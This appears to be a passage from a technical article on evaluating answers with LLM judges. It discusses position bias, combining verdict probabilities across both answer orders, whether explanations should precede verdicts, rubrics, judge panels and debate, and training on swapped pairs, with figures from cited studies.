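Suppose a judge scores two answers separately. It assigns the first answer a 55% probability of a 7 and 45% of an 8, and the second a 55% probability of a 7 and 45% of a 5. The most likely score is 7 for both, so comparing those scores gives a tie. The mean scores are 7.45 and 6.10, which favour the first answer.

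The same thing happens with two orders. In the running example, the most likely verdict is Y when X comes first and X when X comes second, so the result is a tie. Averaging the probabilities from the two calls gives X a 60% probability.

Wang and colleagues found that the mean was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. Ties explain much of the difference. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B scored answers on a scale from 1 to 9 without explanations, their most likely scores tied on 17% and 35% of the RewardBench pairs, respectively. On those pairs, the better answer had the higher mean score about 70% of the time.

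In direct comparisons, the most important step was to combine the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when the researchers took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, counting a tie as half a point. It was 73.1% when they added the probabilities first and then took the most likely verdict. This gain implies that at least 32% of the pairs had been counted as ties even though one answer had the higher total probability. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points, probably because its verdicts rarely differed between orders.

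Reading the probabilities of the possible verdict tokens, instead of sampling one, removes the random draw and recovers weak preferences without extra calls. It doesn't cancel a preference for one slot unless the experimenter also swaps the order. It requires an interface that exposes the probabilities, and OpenAI's returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens. If the judge writes an explanation before its verdict, the probabilities depend on that explanation and could be quite different in another run.

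### Whether the judge should reason first

Wang and colleagues also found that the judges were much more certain of their verdicts when an explanation came first. When GPT-4o chose between two RewardBench answers, the average standard deviation of its verdict was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers measured position bias as the gap between the verdict probabilities before and after the answers swapped places, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete reversal). Omitting explanations barely changed GPT-4o's average gap on RewardBench (0.087, compared with 0.086 with explanations), but it cut the average squared gap from 0.083 to 0.037. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so there were fewer extreme reversals and more small shifts. The squared gap fell for both judges in every pairwise format tested.

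*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025) seems to contradict this. Most judges became less consistent when the researchers asked for the verdict alone instead of a detailed explanation followed by the verdict, as in their standard prompt. Qwen3-30B's instability rose by 52% on the harder set of answers, though DeepSeek-V3 and a few other strong judges stayed stable or improved there.

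The two studies measured different things, so both results could be true of a single judge. Suppose that, with explanations, swapping the order completely reverses the judge's verdict on one pair in ten and has no effect on the others. The average squared gap is 0.10, and the two orders give different verdicts on 10% of pairs. Without explanations, suppose that every candidate has a 55% chance of winning in one order and a 45% chance in the other. Each gap is only 0.10, so the average squared gap is 0.01. But the most likely verdict changes on every pair, and if the judge samples its verdicts, the two orders give different verdicts about half the time.

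Averaging probabilities over both orders can cancel many small shifts of this kind. Evaluators who read only the text verdicts can't do this, so they have more reason to ask for an explanation.

The effect of omitting explanations on accuracy also depends on the judge. In direct comparisons using the mean of the probabilities, omitting them raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but lowered it from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell on both, from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench and from 80.0% to 76.5% on MT-Bench. This agrees with the December study's finding that weaker judges need the explanation more. That study also found that GPT-OSS-120b became more consistent as its built-in reasoning effort increased from low to high. Omitting reasoning is therefore best reserved for strong judges whose probabilities are available, and only after a test on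 labelled pairs.

### Fixed rubrics and panels

A judge may also apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. To prevent this, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every comparison. Order disagreement fell by 16.1%, but most of it remained. The method adds little computation because one rubric serves all 15 pairings of six answers. However, the judge would apply a poor rubric just as consistently as a good one.

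The study also combined the verdicts of three different judges. On the easier answers, a panel of weaker models gave different verdicts when the order changed on 11.6% of pairs, compared with 13.3% for its best member. On the harder answers, the figures were 40.0% and 41.5%. A panel of stronger models improved by half a percentage point on each set. These gains are small for three times as many calls if order effects are the main concern. A panel can cancel position preferences only if its members favor different positions, which swapping doesn't require.

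Letting several copies of one model debate usually increased disagreement. For Qwen3-4B, disagreement on the easier answers rose from 12.9% to 33.4%. For Qwen3-30B, disagreement on the harder answers fell from 64.9% to 51.8%. But in the same paper's main results, that judge's disagreement rate on the harder set was only 41.3% without any debate, so the improvement may reflect an unusually high baseline.

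### Training on swapped pairs

Training can, in principle, reduce a judge's slot preference without adding calls at the time of use. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained JudgeLM, a set of judges, on GPT-4's scores and swapped the two answers, along with their scores, in some examples so that the better answer would not always be in the same slot. UniSRM also learned from pairs in random order, but it still had a strong slot preference.

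On pairs the judge can't tell apart, rewarding correct verdicts does nothing to discourage it from always choosing the same slot. Training on the probability of the correct verdict gives a better signal. With the correct answer equally often in each slot, the average loss for a judge that gives the first slot a probability of $p$ is

$$-\tfrac12\left[\ln p+\ln(1-p)\right].$$

The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1.12 when $p$ is 0.88, so training pushes the judge towards an even split. This may not remove the order flips, because if $p$ is 0.51 after training and the judge always outputs the most likely token, it will still choose the first slot every time.

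Judges trained for evaluation are often more consistent than their base models. On the harder answers in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, order disagreement was 81.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 52.8% for M-Prometheus-7B, a 2025 judge built on it. JudgeLRM-7B, also from 2025, had 64.3% disagreement, but the smaller JudgeLRM-3B did worse than its base model, at 75.7% compared with 68.7%. The researchers suspect that JudgeLRM-3B learned biases from its training data.

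These comparisons don't show how much swapped pairs contribute, because the judges also differed in their training examples and methods. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same pairs for the same number of steps, showing one copy each pair in only one order and the other copy each pair in both orders.
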